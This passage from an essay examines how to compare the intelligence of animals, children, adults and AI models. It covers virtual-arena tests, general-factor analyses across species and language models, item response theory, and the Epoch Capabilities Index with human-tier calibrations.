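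In *A Little Less Conversation, a Little More Action, Please*, Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues (2024) tested three language models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on the same 40 tasks as the children. The models had not been trained in the arena. Each model wrote short scripts, such as "turn 45 degrees, then go forward 10 units", and received one new picture after each script finished. The models passed some tasks on the first two levels and almost none on the hardest, and the children did better on every level. Showing the models a worked example made little difference overall.

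Some of these failures came from the controls. A model that turned all the way around in one command never saw the food it had turned past. Models often aimed slightly off and rolled just beside the food. The models could use at most 30 scripts per task, while the children could keep pressing keys until time ran out.

More recent models have been given similar tasks outside the arena. In July 2026 Anthropic published *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), in which language models steered a four-legged robot while a separate neural network moved its legs. The eleven tasks included finding a red ball behind obstacles and getting through a maze. The best model, Claude Mythos Preview, scored 54 out of 100 overall. One task resembled the transparent wall, with a visible goal behind invisible barriers. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 15 percent on it, and the newer Opus 4.7 scored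 3 percent.

Language models do much better when the maze is written out as text. In *CheeseBench*, Bugaud (2026) turned nine standard rat and mouse experiments into maps of typed characters. The models had to discover the goal from rewards alone. Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded in 86.7 percent of trials, compared with 38 percent for random moves and about 79 percent for rodents. It also solved every trial of an eight-arm maze that requires remembering which arms have been visited, while rodents solve about 70 percent.

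This result does not show that the model outperforms a rat, because Bugaud estimated the rodent figures from published experiments that used other procedures, and counted each model's best result from three ways of drawing each map. The text version of the Morris water maze can also be solved without learning. A rat has to learn the location of a platform hidden under water, but the typed map marks the platform with a symbol, so a simple program that finds the symbol and plots a route to it succeeds every time.

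Tests with pictures also give mixed results. *Do Vision-Language Models Have Internal World Models?* reports that leading models in 2025 matched or beat people at comparing the sizes of objects, but scored at most 70 percent at combining several views of a scene, where people score above 90. The models' spatial reasoning was uneven on these tests and the robot tasks, but the same generation of models did far better with typed maps.

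### Performance and competence

In a 2020 paper on comparing people with machines, the psychologist Chaz Firestone borrowed cognitive science's distinction between performance, which is what someone does on a test, and competence, which is the knowledge or ability behind it. A test-taker who has the competence can still fail for an unrelated reason, such as clumsy controls. Shortcuts also make test results misleading, because they let a test-taker perform well without the competence.

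Two of the hardest tasks copy experiments in which an animal pulls a string or hook to bring food closer. Voudouris and colleagues note that gorilla infants solve the physical version at about 26 weeks of age and human infants at about 42. Yet the 6-to-10-year-olds did poorly on the simulated version, so taking the scores at face value would mean ranking a baby gorilla above a ten-year-old child. In the simulation, the hook was too large to see all at once, and the ball could push but not pull.

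Firestone recommends giving machines human limits or people the machine's limits, and otherwise adapting the task to each. The arena study did this only in part. The children had twice as much time because they react more slowly, and they could learn from one task to the next. The agents had trained for millions of steps and received their own speed as numbers, while the children had to read theirs from a display. This may explain why the two best agents beat the average child at several tasks in the dark.

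Some adjustments change what the test measures. When language models controlled a robot's joints directly, Berman and colleagues paused the simulation while the model chose its next move. Keeping a legged robot upright in real time takes about 83 decisions per second, and the models made fewer than one. The pause removes slowness as a reason for failure, so the test better shows whether a model understands balance. But a real robot can fall while the model is deciding, so a measure of what the model can do in the world should include its slowness.

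### What a human baseline needs

A human baseline is the set of human results that researchers compare with a machine's. In 2025 Kevin Wei and colleagues reviewed 115 human baselines used in evaluations of AI models. They concluded that the usual methods were not rigorous or well documented enough to support firm conclusions about differences between people and AI.

The arena study reports similar weaknesses. The researchers recruited the children through social media and could not see whether a parent or older sibling was helping. They did not record the children's sex or ethnicity, so nobody can tell how well the sample represents children in general.

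*LEVANTE-bench* (Tan, Cardinal and colleagues, 2026) had a much stronger baseline. It compared models with data from 1,547 children aged 5 to 12 in Colombia, Canada and Germany, on six tasks that psychologists had already checked for reliability. Each model answered every question at least ten times, with the answers in a different order each time, so that a preference for option A would not be counted as knowledge. The study also compared wrong answers, and found that in mathematics and sentence understanding, small models' errors resembled those of less able children, while larger models' errors were closer to those of more able children.

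All the models, including GPT 5.3 and Gemini 3 Flash, performed close to chance at mental rotation (recognising a shape after it has been turned). They did well at vocabulary and mathematics. A child and a model could therefore have the same average across the six tasks but very different abilities.

### Apes below and adults above

The arena could in principle supply all three scores for the gap ratio, but so far only children and AI agents have used it. The animals that inspired the tasks solved physical versions of them. Voudouris and colleagues (2022) describe the children's version as a step towards testing animals, perhaps with a joystick or touchscreen. This is feasible, since chimpanzees have already searched for hidden fruit in another virtual world, AP Explorer 3D. Its developers did not test AI agents in it.

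The tasks also leave little room to score higher than adult humans. Each of the 40 tasks was solved by at least six of the 52 children, so practised adults could probably pass most of them. A superintelligence could then outscore those adults mainly by reaching the food sooner. If apes averaged 50 percent of the possible points and adults 90 percent, even a perfect score would give a gap ratio of only 0.25.

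Researchers could extend the test to measure higher levels of ability, because the software can automatically generate new tasks with larger mazes and more hidden food. But many of these would mainly test memory and quick reactions, at which fairly simple programs can already beat people. Tasks with tools are better suited to testing harder reasoning, though their designers would still have to decide how many points each extra step of reasoning should earn.

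## A general factor of intelligence within and across species

The designers of most tests decide how much each task counts towards the total, whereas factor analysis derives the weights from the results. If those who do well on one task tend to do well on the others, a statistician can summarise all the tasks in a single score, which gives most weight to the tasks that correlate most strongly with the rest. Charles Spearman introduced this idea for people in 1904, and researchers have since applied it to mice, whole primate species and language models.

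### From correlations to a factor

The British health study UK Biobank gave its volunteers several mental tests. The table shows the correlations between four of these tests, as reported in *Cognitive Test Scores in UK Biobank*. A correlation of 0 means that results on one test don't help predict results on the other, and 1 means that they match perfectly. Faster reactions and fewer memory errors count as higher scores.

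| | Number memory | Reasoning | Reactions | Visual memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number memory | 1 | 0.39 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Reasoning | 0.39 | 1 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| Reactions | 0.13 | 0.18 | 1 | 0.12 |
| Visual memory | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.12 | 1 |

Every correlation is positive, a pattern that psychologists call a positive manifold. Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of the tests that best captures the differences between people. Here, that sum explains 40 percent of the variance, the usual measure of how much scores differ. Each test's correlation with the sum is its loading. The loadings are about 0.77 for reasoning, 0.72 for number memory, 0.50 for visual memory and 0.49 for reactions. Reasoning has the highest loading because it correlates most strongly with the other tests. The squares of the four loadings average 0.40, the share of variance explained.

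Such a component is only a mathematical summary of the correlations. *Personality in the chimpanzees of Gombe National Park* explains that a factor is an unobserved variable that a statistical model uses to account for them. Component analysis and factor analysis are closely related, and many studies of animal intelligence call the first component a general factor.

The share of variance explained can look more impressive than it is. If k tests all have the same correlation r with one another, the first component explains this share:

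[1 + (k − 1) × r] / k

Four uncorrelated tests would therefore still give a first component that explains 25 percent of the variance. In a small sample, chance correlations raise the share further. *Investigating the relationship between physical cognitive tasks and a social cognitive task* (Blackburn, Ashton and colleagues, 2024) found no significant correlation between any two tasks given to wild magpies, yet the first component explained 41 percent.

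### Why g and G can come apart

Psychologists call the general factor among individuals g. *The evolution of general intelligence* (Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik, 2017) uses a capital G for the corresponding factor among species, which researchers calculate from each species' typical performance.

A general factor across species (G) can exist without one within species (g), and vice versa. Suppose three species average 10, 20 and 30 on one test, and the same on another. The species that do better on one test also do better on the other, as G requires. But within each species, the animals that score a point above average on one test could score a point below average on the other, so there would be no g. If the averages were instead 10, 20 and 30 on one test and 30, 20 and 10 on the other, there would be no G, but there could still be a g if, within each species, the animals that did better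 on one test also did better on the other.

The general factor can also have different causes within and across species. In a commentary on the review by Burkart and colleagues, Rosalind Arden and Brendan Zietsch suggest that g within a species could come from harmful mutations. Random damage to a complex system usually makes it work worse, so an animal with many such mutations might do slightly worse at everything, even if its abilities had no mental process in common. Differences between species would need another explanation, such as brain size.

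The scale that ranks people on g can't simply be extended downwards to include apes, because it describes differences among humans, and the gap between humans and apes is a difference between species.

### Evidence within species

The best animal evidence for g comes from mice. Burkart and colleagues report that one factor generally explains 30 to 40 percent of the variance in how well mice learn mazes, tell smells apart and remember what to avoid. Mice with a high g also do better on separate tests of attention, working memory and reasoning. A team led by Matzel took 21 further measurements of 43 mice and found that the mice's g did not simply reflect fear, general activity, or sensory or motor ability. This makes it less likely that the contextual variables Macphail warned about explain the factor, although mice that explored more tended to have a higher g.

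Results for apes conflict. Herrmann's team reanalysed results from most of the tasks in its ape and child battery and found two factors in chimpanzees and three in children, but no g in either. Psychologists find g in almost every large set of human test results, so its absence in the children suggests that the battery may be bad at detecting it. Hopkins's team later gave 13 of the battery's tasks to 99 chimpanzees and found g. The results were stable when it retested 86 of the animals two years later, and genetic differences accounted for about half of the variation in g.

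Differences in statistical method explain part of the disagreement. Herrmann's team sorted the tasks into domains in advance, while Hopkins's team grouped them by their correlations. Even the Hopkins data seem to lack a general factor after rotation, a common procedure that makes each factor load heavily on a few tasks. Burkart and colleagues recommend leaving the factors unrotated when looking for g.

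Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues (2020) avoided these choices in *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?* by averaging the correlations directly. The average of 555 correlations between pairs of abilities was 0.185 (95 percent confidence interval 0.087 to 0.287), which means that an animal's result in one task explains only about 3 percent of the variance in another. They conclude that support for general intelligence in animals is relatively weak, and argue that careless use of factor methods can produce spurious results.

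This finding is compatible with those from mice. If six tasks all have correlations of 0.185 with one another, the first component explains 32 percent of the variance, compared with 17 percent if the tasks are uncorrelated. A mouse study can therefore report a factor of typical size even though performance on each task only weakly predicts performance on the others. The animal correlation is similar to the average of 0.19 among the four Biobank tests in humans, but lower than in standard human batteries. Flaim and Blaisdell (2024), in *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)*, write that g explains about half of the variance in humans, which would require an average correlation of about 0.44 across ten tests.

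Flaim and Blaisdell built a test battery for pigeons because researchers often give pigeons, people and other primates similar tasks. According to their paper's title, they found evidence for a general structure in pigeons too. Such a result can show that pigeons' abilities are organised somewhat like human ones, but a high g only means that a pigeon is clever compared with other pigeons.

### What might lie behind the factor

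Burkart and colleagues think the animal evidence fits general intelligence better than separate, specialised skills. They cite the links between general intelligence and both working memory and reasoning in mice, and between G and self-control in primates. Across eleven kinds of primate, G accounted for about two thirds of the variance in self-control, which a different team had measured.

Their critics accept many of the correlations but doubt this interpretation. In *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution*, Shuker, Barrett and colleagues (2017) call general intelligence a statistical abstraction and say that it cannot reveal how the mind works or evolved. Van der Maas and colleagues use a mathematical model to show how a general factor could arise without any common ability. In the model, abilities start out independent and come to correlate because progress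 in each helps the others develop.

Training could help decide between these views. If one core ability underlies g, improving it should also improve performance on very different tasks. Working-memory training raised g in mice, but Ruben Arslan and colleagues, in another commentary on the review, point out that human training studies have not established such broad effects.

The cause of the general factor matters for the gap ratio because it affects whether a score would mean the same thing in a very different mind. If G in primates mainly reflects brain size, it might have no counterpart in an AI. A score with no single cause could still usefully summarize performance, but its unit would depend on the tests and test-takers used to derive it.

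### Evidence across species

In 2006, Deaner and colleagues combined the results of nine kinds of laboratory task for 24 groups of primates. A single scale correctly predicted about 85 percent of the rankings, and great apes did better than all other primates.

In a 2011 study, Reader and colleagues used observations from the wild instead. They searched more than 4,000 articles for cases of innovation, social learning, tool use, deception, and getting at hidden or enclosed food in 62 primate species. One component explained 65 percent of the variance between species. Fernandes and colleagues (2014) found a similar factor that explained almost 62 percent, but they used largely the same records, so their study is not an independent confirmation. *The ten-million-year explosion* (Peñaherrera-Aguirre, Sarraf and colleagues, 2023) provides better support, reporting a correlation of 0.48 between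 Reader's scores and Deaner's laboratory scale.

Scientists record more clever behaviour in species they study more, and they have studied chimpanzees far more than most monkeys. Researchers correct for this by using a species' number of publications to predict how many reports of such behaviour it would have, then scoring it on the difference between the actual and predicted numbers. *Brains, innovations, tools and cultural transmission* reports that chimpanzees and bonobos, orangutans, and capuchin monkeys account for 96 percent of recorded cases of tool use in primates. After the correction, their rates are still 2 to 5 standard deviations above the average.

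The correction can't account for how much a species needs tools or has the chance to use them. Primates of the same species use tools much more in captivity than in the wild. Chimpanzees and orangutans also depend more than gorillas do on food they have to extract. On the corrected scale of Peñaherrera-Aguirre and colleagues, gorillas score 0.02 and bonobos 0.14, while Guinea baboons score 0.74. The laboratory scale, however, ranks all the great apes above the baboons.

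Studies that test many individuals from several species often find no general factor. Amici and colleagues found none in 99 animals from seven primate species. Burkart and colleagues suggest that results from individuals contain more noise than species averages, and that small differences in G may be hard to detect when the species are similar.

Woodley of Menie and colleagues reanalysed such mixed data and proposed another explanation, that tasks with a floor or ceiling hide differences in general ability. Woodley of Menie and Peñaherrera-Aguirre found a correlation of 0.918 between estimates of g and G in a 2023 reanalysis, but only when they used tasks on which scores varied enough. Peñaherrera-Aguirre and colleagues take this as evidence that G is g on a larger scale, and Burkart's team has accepted the explanation. Removing tasks with a floor or ceiling is sensible, but the same rule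 also removes tasks at which the species really are about equally good, which makes a general factor easier to find.

### General factors in AI models

Researchers can test many more AI models than apes. Ilić and Gignac, in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), found a general factor that explained about 66 percent of the variance in the results of 591 models. Models with more parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, scored higher on this factor, with diminishing returns. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that a general factor explained 75 percent of the variance for 156 models on ten benchmarks, and *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports 90 percent for 19 models on five.

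These percentages do not show that AI is more unified than the human mind. A sample of models from several years mixes old, weak systems with new, strong ones, much as a sample of primates may mix lemurs with apes. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, notes that models separated by years differ on almost any task, which raises the correlations. The general factor therefore partly measures how recent a model is and how much computing power went into it. The factors found also depend on the choice of benchmarks. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an earlier study that found separate factors for reasoning and for language modelling (predicting text).

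Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found that one main component explained about half of the variance in the data behind the organization's capability index. In the remaining variation, a second component was borderline significant compared with random data. Models scored high on it if they were relatively good at carrying out tasks on a computer but weak at vision and very hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, so Epoch AI called the component "Claudiness". The five lowest were all OpenAI models, including GPT-5.

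Epoch AI considers two explanations for the main component. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability improves performance on tasks that seem unrelated. In a "contingent" world, developers have to work on each skill separately, but customers want all of them, so the scores rise together. Benchmark results would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch AI takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's focus on coding did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

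In a deep world, a superintelligence's high general score would be a good guide to its performance on tasks that nobody had tested. The score would be a less reliable guide in a contingent world, because it could come from a system that excels at everything its developers worked on and is mediocre elsewhere.

### A unit that changes with the sample

Factor scores are usually expressed in standard deviations from the sample average. A chimpanzee with a score of 2 is two standard deviations above the average of the primates the researchers included. If they add several species that perform very poorly, the average falls and the spread grows, so every score changes even though no animal's performance has.

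This change of unit and zero point would not affect the gap ratio on a single test, but it can when several tests are combined, because standardising also sets how much each test counts. Suppose an ape, a human and a machine score 10, 20 and 60 on one test and 10, 50 and 60 on another. The machine's lead over the human is four times the human's lead over the ape on the first test, but a quarter of it on the second. If both tests have a standard deviation of 10, the combined gap ratio is 1. Adding test-takers who differ widely on the first test might raise its standard deviation to 20. Points on that test would then count half as much, and the ratio would fall to 0.67. If the second test's standard deviation doubled instead, the ratio would rise to 1.5. Factor analysis would change the weights further, because new test-takers also change the correlations between tests.

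### Humans on the primate scale

Peñaherrera-Aguirre and colleagues estimated the human G score from brain volume. They used the behaviour scores of 68 living primate species to fit a line between brain volume and G, then extended the line to humans and 68 extinct species. Human brain volume was 1,349 cubic centimetres, while the largest among the living nonhuman species was the gorilla's, at 490.

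They fitted the line in three ways, two of which account for the resemblance between related species. The table shows the scores in standard deviations, and the last column gives the human–chimpanzee gap divided by the chimpanzee–gorilla gap.

| Way of fitting the line | Human | Chimpanzee | Bonobo | Gorilla | Ratio of gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced major axis | 5.15 | 1.26 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 3.2 |
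| Reduced major axis, allowing for relatedness | 5.30 | 0.18 | −0.18 | −0.22 | 12.7 |
| Least squares, allowing for relatedness | 4.78 | 2.27 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 1.2 |

The average of the three methods puts humans at 5.08 and chimpanzees at 1.24, a gap of 3.84 standard deviations. But the gap is about 2.5 with one method and 5.1 with another. The chimpanzees' score also varies widely between methods, even though their recorded behaviour is the same for all three. A steeper line gives humans and their large-brained extinct relatives higher scores, which widens the spread of the sample and brings the living apes closer together. Depending on the method, the human–chimpanzee gap can therefore be slightly larger than the chimpanzee–gorilla gap or almost 13 times as large.

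Brain volume is also a poor guide to G among the great apes. The extinct *Paranthropus robustus* had a brain volume of 493 cubic centimetres, almost the same as a gorilla's, but its estimated score is 1.47, while the gorilla's score from behaviour is 0.02. Neanderthals score slightly above modern humans, at 5.31, only because their brains were larger.

Peñaherrera-Aguirre and colleagues compared their scores with estimates of how readily each species changes a learned response, and found a close match. But they acknowledge that the two sets are not fully independent, because both use brain volume to fill in missing values. The match is therefore only weak evidence that the score of 5.08 is right for humans.

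On the averaged scale, a superintelligence would need a score of about 8.9 to be as far above humans as humans are above chimpanzees. There is no way to tell whether an AI would reach that score, because it has no brain volume, and reports of foraging and deception in the wild do not apply to it.

### Measuring generality in a single agent

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, object that g describes a population and does not measure how general any one agent is. They propose two separate measures, capability and generality, and apply them to humans, other animals and AI systems. Capability adds up an agent's success across levels of difficulty. Generality measures how consistently the agent succeeds on easier tasks before it begins to fail.

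Suppose there are ten equally spaced levels of difficulty. One agent solves every task at the first five levels and none above them, while another solves half the tasks at every level. Both have a capability of 5, but the first is much more general. The second may be a specialist that solves even the hardest tasks of one kind and fails the easiest of another.

Adding a new AI model to the comparison does not have to change an ape's score on either measure, which is a clear advantage over factor scores. But the testers need a scale of difficulty that does not depend on a population. If they define difficulty by the share of people who fail a task, all tasks that no human can solve count as equally hard, so the scale cannot show how far a superintelligence exceeds humans.

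## Item response theory and the Epoch Capabilities Index

Item response theory scores test-takers in a way that depends less on who else takes the test. Its models estimate each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty together, on one scale, so we can compare test-takers who answered different questions. Examiners have long used such models for school tests, and Epoch AI now uses one to compare AI models.

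### The Rasch model

The simplest version comes from the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, who published it in 1960. It gives each test-taker one number, the ability θ, and each question one number, the difficulty β. The probability of a right answer depends only on the difference between them:

P(right answer) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − β)))

A test-taker whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50 percent chance of answering correctly. The odds of a correct answer, which are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure, are e^(θ − β), where θ is the test-taker's ability and β is the question's difficulty. If we divide one test-taker's odds on a question by another's, the difficulty cancels out, so a lead of 2 units in ability multiplies the odds by e², or about 7.4, on every question.

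| Difficulty of question | Chance of success, ability 1 | Chance of success, ability 3 | Lead in percentage points | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 95% | 22 | 7.4 |
| 2 | 27% | 73% | 46 | 7.4 |
| 4 | 5% | 27% | 22 | 7.4 |

The size of the lead depends on which questions the tester chose if it is measured in percentage points, but not if it is measured in odds. Stanford AIMS Lab explains that if the model fits, a tester can estimate someone's ability from any subset of questions whose difficulties are known.

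Real questions often don't fit, because some separate strong from weak test-takers more sharply than others. The two-parameter model therefore gives each question a slope, a, as well as a difficulty:

P(right answer) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − β)))

A lead of 2 units now multiplies the odds by 2.7 on a question with a slope of 0.5, by 7.4 with a slope of 1, and by 55 with a slope of 2. Right answers also no longer count equally. *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory behind AI evaluations, points out that two models with the same accuracy can receive different ability estimates. Suppose a test has two questions of difficulty 0, with slopes of 0.5 and 2. Someone who gets only the steeper question right has an estimated ability of 0.86, and someone who gets only the flatter one right has −0.86, though both scored 50 percent.

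### Does the model earn an interval scale?

The gap ratio needs an interval scale, but we can't lay abilities end to end to measure them, as we can with rods. In 1964 the psychologist Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey described another way to build such a scale, called additive conjoint measurement. They showed that if two factors jointly produce a result, the order of the results can be enough to put both factors on interval scales with a common unit. On a test, the factors are the test-taker's ability and the question's difficulty, and the result is the chance of a right answer.

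The order has to meet certain conditions. One is that test-takers rank the same way on every question. Another, called double cancellation, requires leads in ability and steps in difficulty to add up consistently. Suppose Ada does at least as well on question 2 as Ben does on question 1, and Ben does at least as well on question 3 as Cleo does on question 2. Ada's lead over Ben then makes up for the step in difficulty from question 1 to question 2, and Ben's lead over Cleo makes up for the step from question 2 to question 3. Ada's lead over Cleo must therefore make up for both steps, so Ada should do at least as well on question 3 as Cleo does on question 1. If she does worse, no numbers for ability and difficulty can reproduce the results by subtraction. If all the conditions hold, including some technical ones, the numbers are fixed except for the choice of unit and zero.

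The Rasch model meets these conditions by construction. The two-parameter model fails double cancellation unless all the slopes are equal, because the odds of a correct answer rise with ability at a different rate for each question. According to Stanford AIMS Lab, the two-parameter model's ability scale is an interval scale only because the statistician assumes a particular curve.

Researchers can check the conditions more directly for AI models than for people. A person remembers a question, so a tester learns only whether one attempt succeeded. A language model that keeps no memory between attempts can answer the same question hundreds of times, which gives a good estimate of its chance of success. The tester can then let the curve take any rising shape and see whether ability minus difficulty still explains the results. Passing this check means little if the tester first deleted the questions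 that didn't fit, because almost any data will pass once enough questions are deleted.

Frederic Lord, one of the founders of item response theory, objected that the answers do not single out one scale even when the model fits perfectly. We can replace every ability and every difficulty with its exponential, so that t = e^θ and d = e^β. The Rasch formula then becomes:

P(right answer) = t / (t + d)

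The two versions predict the same chance of success for every test-taker on every question, so they fit any set of answers equally well. But they give different gaps between abilities. Abilities of 0, 2 and 4 have a gap ratio of 1, while on the stretched scale they become 1, 7.4 and 54.6, with a gap ratio of 7.4.

A defender of conjoint measurement can reply that ability and difficulty combine by subtraction only on the original scale. This is a good reason to reject most stretched scales, which need more complicated rules, but a weaker reason to reject Lord's. On that scale, ability and difficulty combine by division, which is about as simple, and Rasch himself wrote his model in that form. The original unit does have a clear meaning that an IQ point lacks, because an increase of one unit multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7 anywhere on the scale. But treating equal multiples of the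 odds as equal amounts of intelligence is a further assumption.

### Joining 38 benchmarks

Few AI models have been tested on the same benchmarks, because old models were never tested on the new ones and testers stop using a benchmark once most models score close to 100 percent. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) applied the two-parameter formula to whole benchmarks instead of single questions. It used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs.

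The method joins two benchmarks through models that took both. Suppose both benchmarks have a slope of 1, and model B scores 50 percent on the first and 12 percent on the second. The second is then 2 units harder. Model A took only the first and scored 12 percent, which puts it 2 units below B. Model C took only the second and scored 50 percent, which puts it 2 units above B. C is therefore 4 units above A, although the two never took the same benchmark. If B is unusually bad at the kind of task in the second benchmark, the distance between A and C comes out too large.

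Only the differences between scores are meaningful, so someone has to choose a zero and a unit. Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, a test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. Epoch AI's public version, the Epoch Capabilities Index, sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took the lead on the index in November 2026 with a record score of 174, compared with 169 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the previous record holder. Epoch AI had just switched to a Bayesian method, which gives a range of plausible scores for each model. Using this method, it estimates a 72 percent probability that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in an earlier issue that Google's Gemini 4 Argon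 scored 166 in October, before the switch.

A single score hides how a model's ability varies by field. In Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, which also uses the older scoring, GPT-6 Astra scores 170 on a version of the index limited to mathematics. On the software engineering version, it scores 164 and Claude Fable 5.1 scores 167, which fits the pattern Epoch AI named "Claudiness".

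### What ten points mean

Epoch AI's *FAQ* describes the index as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. If that is right, the 24 points between GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5.2 represent a capability gap 1.2 times as large as the 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

The formula supports this only in a limited sense. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. When a model rises from 140 to 150, its expected score goes from 39 to 59 percent on WeirdML and from 25 to 72 percent on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. Those ten points multiply the odds of success by about 2.2 on WeirdML and by about 8 on ARC-AGI. On each benchmark, the factor is the same throughout the scale, but only because Epoch AI assumed an S-shaped curve with this property. Lord's objection therefore applies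 in full to the index, and because the slopes differ, the defence from conjoint measurement is not available.

The *FAQ* warns that other things people care about may not change linearly with index points. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 points roughly corresponded to a doubling of the length of software tasks a model could complete. If that relation had held exactly since then, the upper of the two gaps between models would be 1.2 times as large as the lower one in points, but about 29 times as large in hours of task length.

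Ho and colleagues have already used their scale to compare gains at different capability levels. They estimated that the best models gained 0.35 units a year until about April 2024 and 0.69 units a year afterwards. But this acceleration depends on how the scale is spaced. Someone could halve every interval above the April 2024 level, adjust the curves to match, and predict the same scores with no acceleration. The method can also detect an acceleration by chance. When Ho and colleagues simulated steady progress, it wrongly did so 38 percent of the time on average.

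A different scale can even reverse the order of two models. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) compares Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index with pretraining loss, which measures how well a language model predicts text before it is trained to solve problems. Lower loss is better. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the loss figures.

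| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's internal index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 differ by 22 points on the index but hardly at all in loss. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four models but the second-lowest index score. Kaplan also notes that only the shapes of Anthropic's and OpenAI's loss curves can be compared, since each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units.

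### Human tiers on a single scale

None of these scores shows how far a model's abilities are from people's. General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* adds groups of people, called human tiers, to the scale and treats each group as one test-taker. The lab took the groups' scores from published studies. The "average humans" tier is mostly online crowd workers, "skilled generalists" have advanced education in another field, and "domain experts" have or are working towards a PhD in the subject.

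| Tier | Capability | Lead over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Average human | 0.55 | – |
| Skilled generalist | 1.54 | 0.99 |
| Domain expert | 2.54 | 1.00 |
| Committee of domain experts | 2.97 | 0.43 |
| Top performer | 4.53 | 1.56 |

GPT-5, the best model in the data, scored 2.81, between a single expert and a committee. On this scale, the gap between the average human and the expert is 1.99 units, the same as the gap between the expert and the top performer. On Lord's stretched scale, the second gap is about seven times as large as the first.

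To rank the human groups sensibly, the lab had to remove 8 of the 38 benchmarks, including ARC-AGI, WinoGrande and a test of physical intuition called VPCT. People find these easy, but AI models have found them hard. With all 38 benchmarks, average humans ranked above domain experts because researchers had mostly tested average humans on common-sense questions and the more educated groups on hard science. The scale rates the common-sense questions as difficult because AI models struggled with them. When the lab filled some gaps by assuming that experts would score 100 percent wherever average humans scored above 90 percent, most expert groups moved back above average humans.

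There are also very few human scores, with only two to four in most tiers. The top performer's 4.53 comes from the best player of GeoBench, a game of guessing where a picture was taken, and from one three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad who took a mathematics test. In the next version, the lab moved the medallist to the domain-expert tier.

### Four axes instead of one

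That next version, from the end of August 2026, has nine human tiers, including two for high-school students, and gives every test-taker four abilities instead of one. Each benchmark has four weights, which set how much each ability counts. The formula multiplies each ability by its weight, adds the results, subtracts the difficulty and applies the usual curve, so strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. The lab also tried a formula in which a benchmark requires all its abilities at once, but the calculation did not converge.

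A statistical model with four abilities fit the data much better than a single scale. It scored about 1,000 points higher, with a standard error of 33, on a standard measure of how well a model predicts scores that were not used to fit it. The comparison somewhat favored the four-ability model, because the single scale had to cover all the benchmarks, including those the lab removes when it uses that scale by itself.

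The lab named the four axes after the benchmarks that define them most clearly. The table shows where the best AI models stood in late August 2026.

| Axis | Typical benchmarks | Best AI models compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2, VPCT | Probably above average humans and near skilled generalists, but below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | WMDP, GPQA, FrontierMath | Above all nine tiers, with a probability of 0.85 to 0.95 |
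| Agentic capabilities (long tasks done independently) | GBAEval, Remote Labor Index, SWE-Bench Pro | About level with skilled generalists |
| Older question-answering tests | OpenBookQA, ARC (AI2), BoolQ | Below people, but nobody has tested the newest models |

The models' lead over human experts in science is less impressive than it looks. Domain experts scored 43 percent on the chemistry part of WMDP, which covers knowledge relevant to weapons, while the best model scored 81 percent. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, experts scored 81 percent and the best model 95 percent. But every model since 2023 scores above the human tiers on the science axis, including models that clearly can't do a scientist's work. The lab concludes that scores on these benchmarks depend more on wide recall than on the ability to do research. The human lead on the older tests is also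 uncertain, because most of those scores come from models released by mid-2024.

The table of test-takers and benchmarks is only 6 percent full, with an average of about six scores per test-taker. Many different sets of abilities and weights fit such sparse data equally well, so at first repeated runs of the calculation produced different axes. The lab added two assumptions to make the runs agree. It required an expert to be at least as good as a generalist on every axis, and a committee at least as good as one of its members. It also nudged each new AI model above its predecessor, although the data could override this. The lab therefore assumed the order of the main human tiers and estimated the sizes of the gaps from the data.

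Even so, the data did not determine the sizes of the gaps between people and AI. All ten runs of the final version produced the same axes, but four placed the human tiers differently, on average 2.7 units lower on agentic capabilities and 0.7 units higher on fluid intelligence. In these four runs, AI was close to passing every human tier on agentic capabilities but still below average humans on fluid intelligence. Both solutions fit the scores equally well.

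### Questions that are harder for one group

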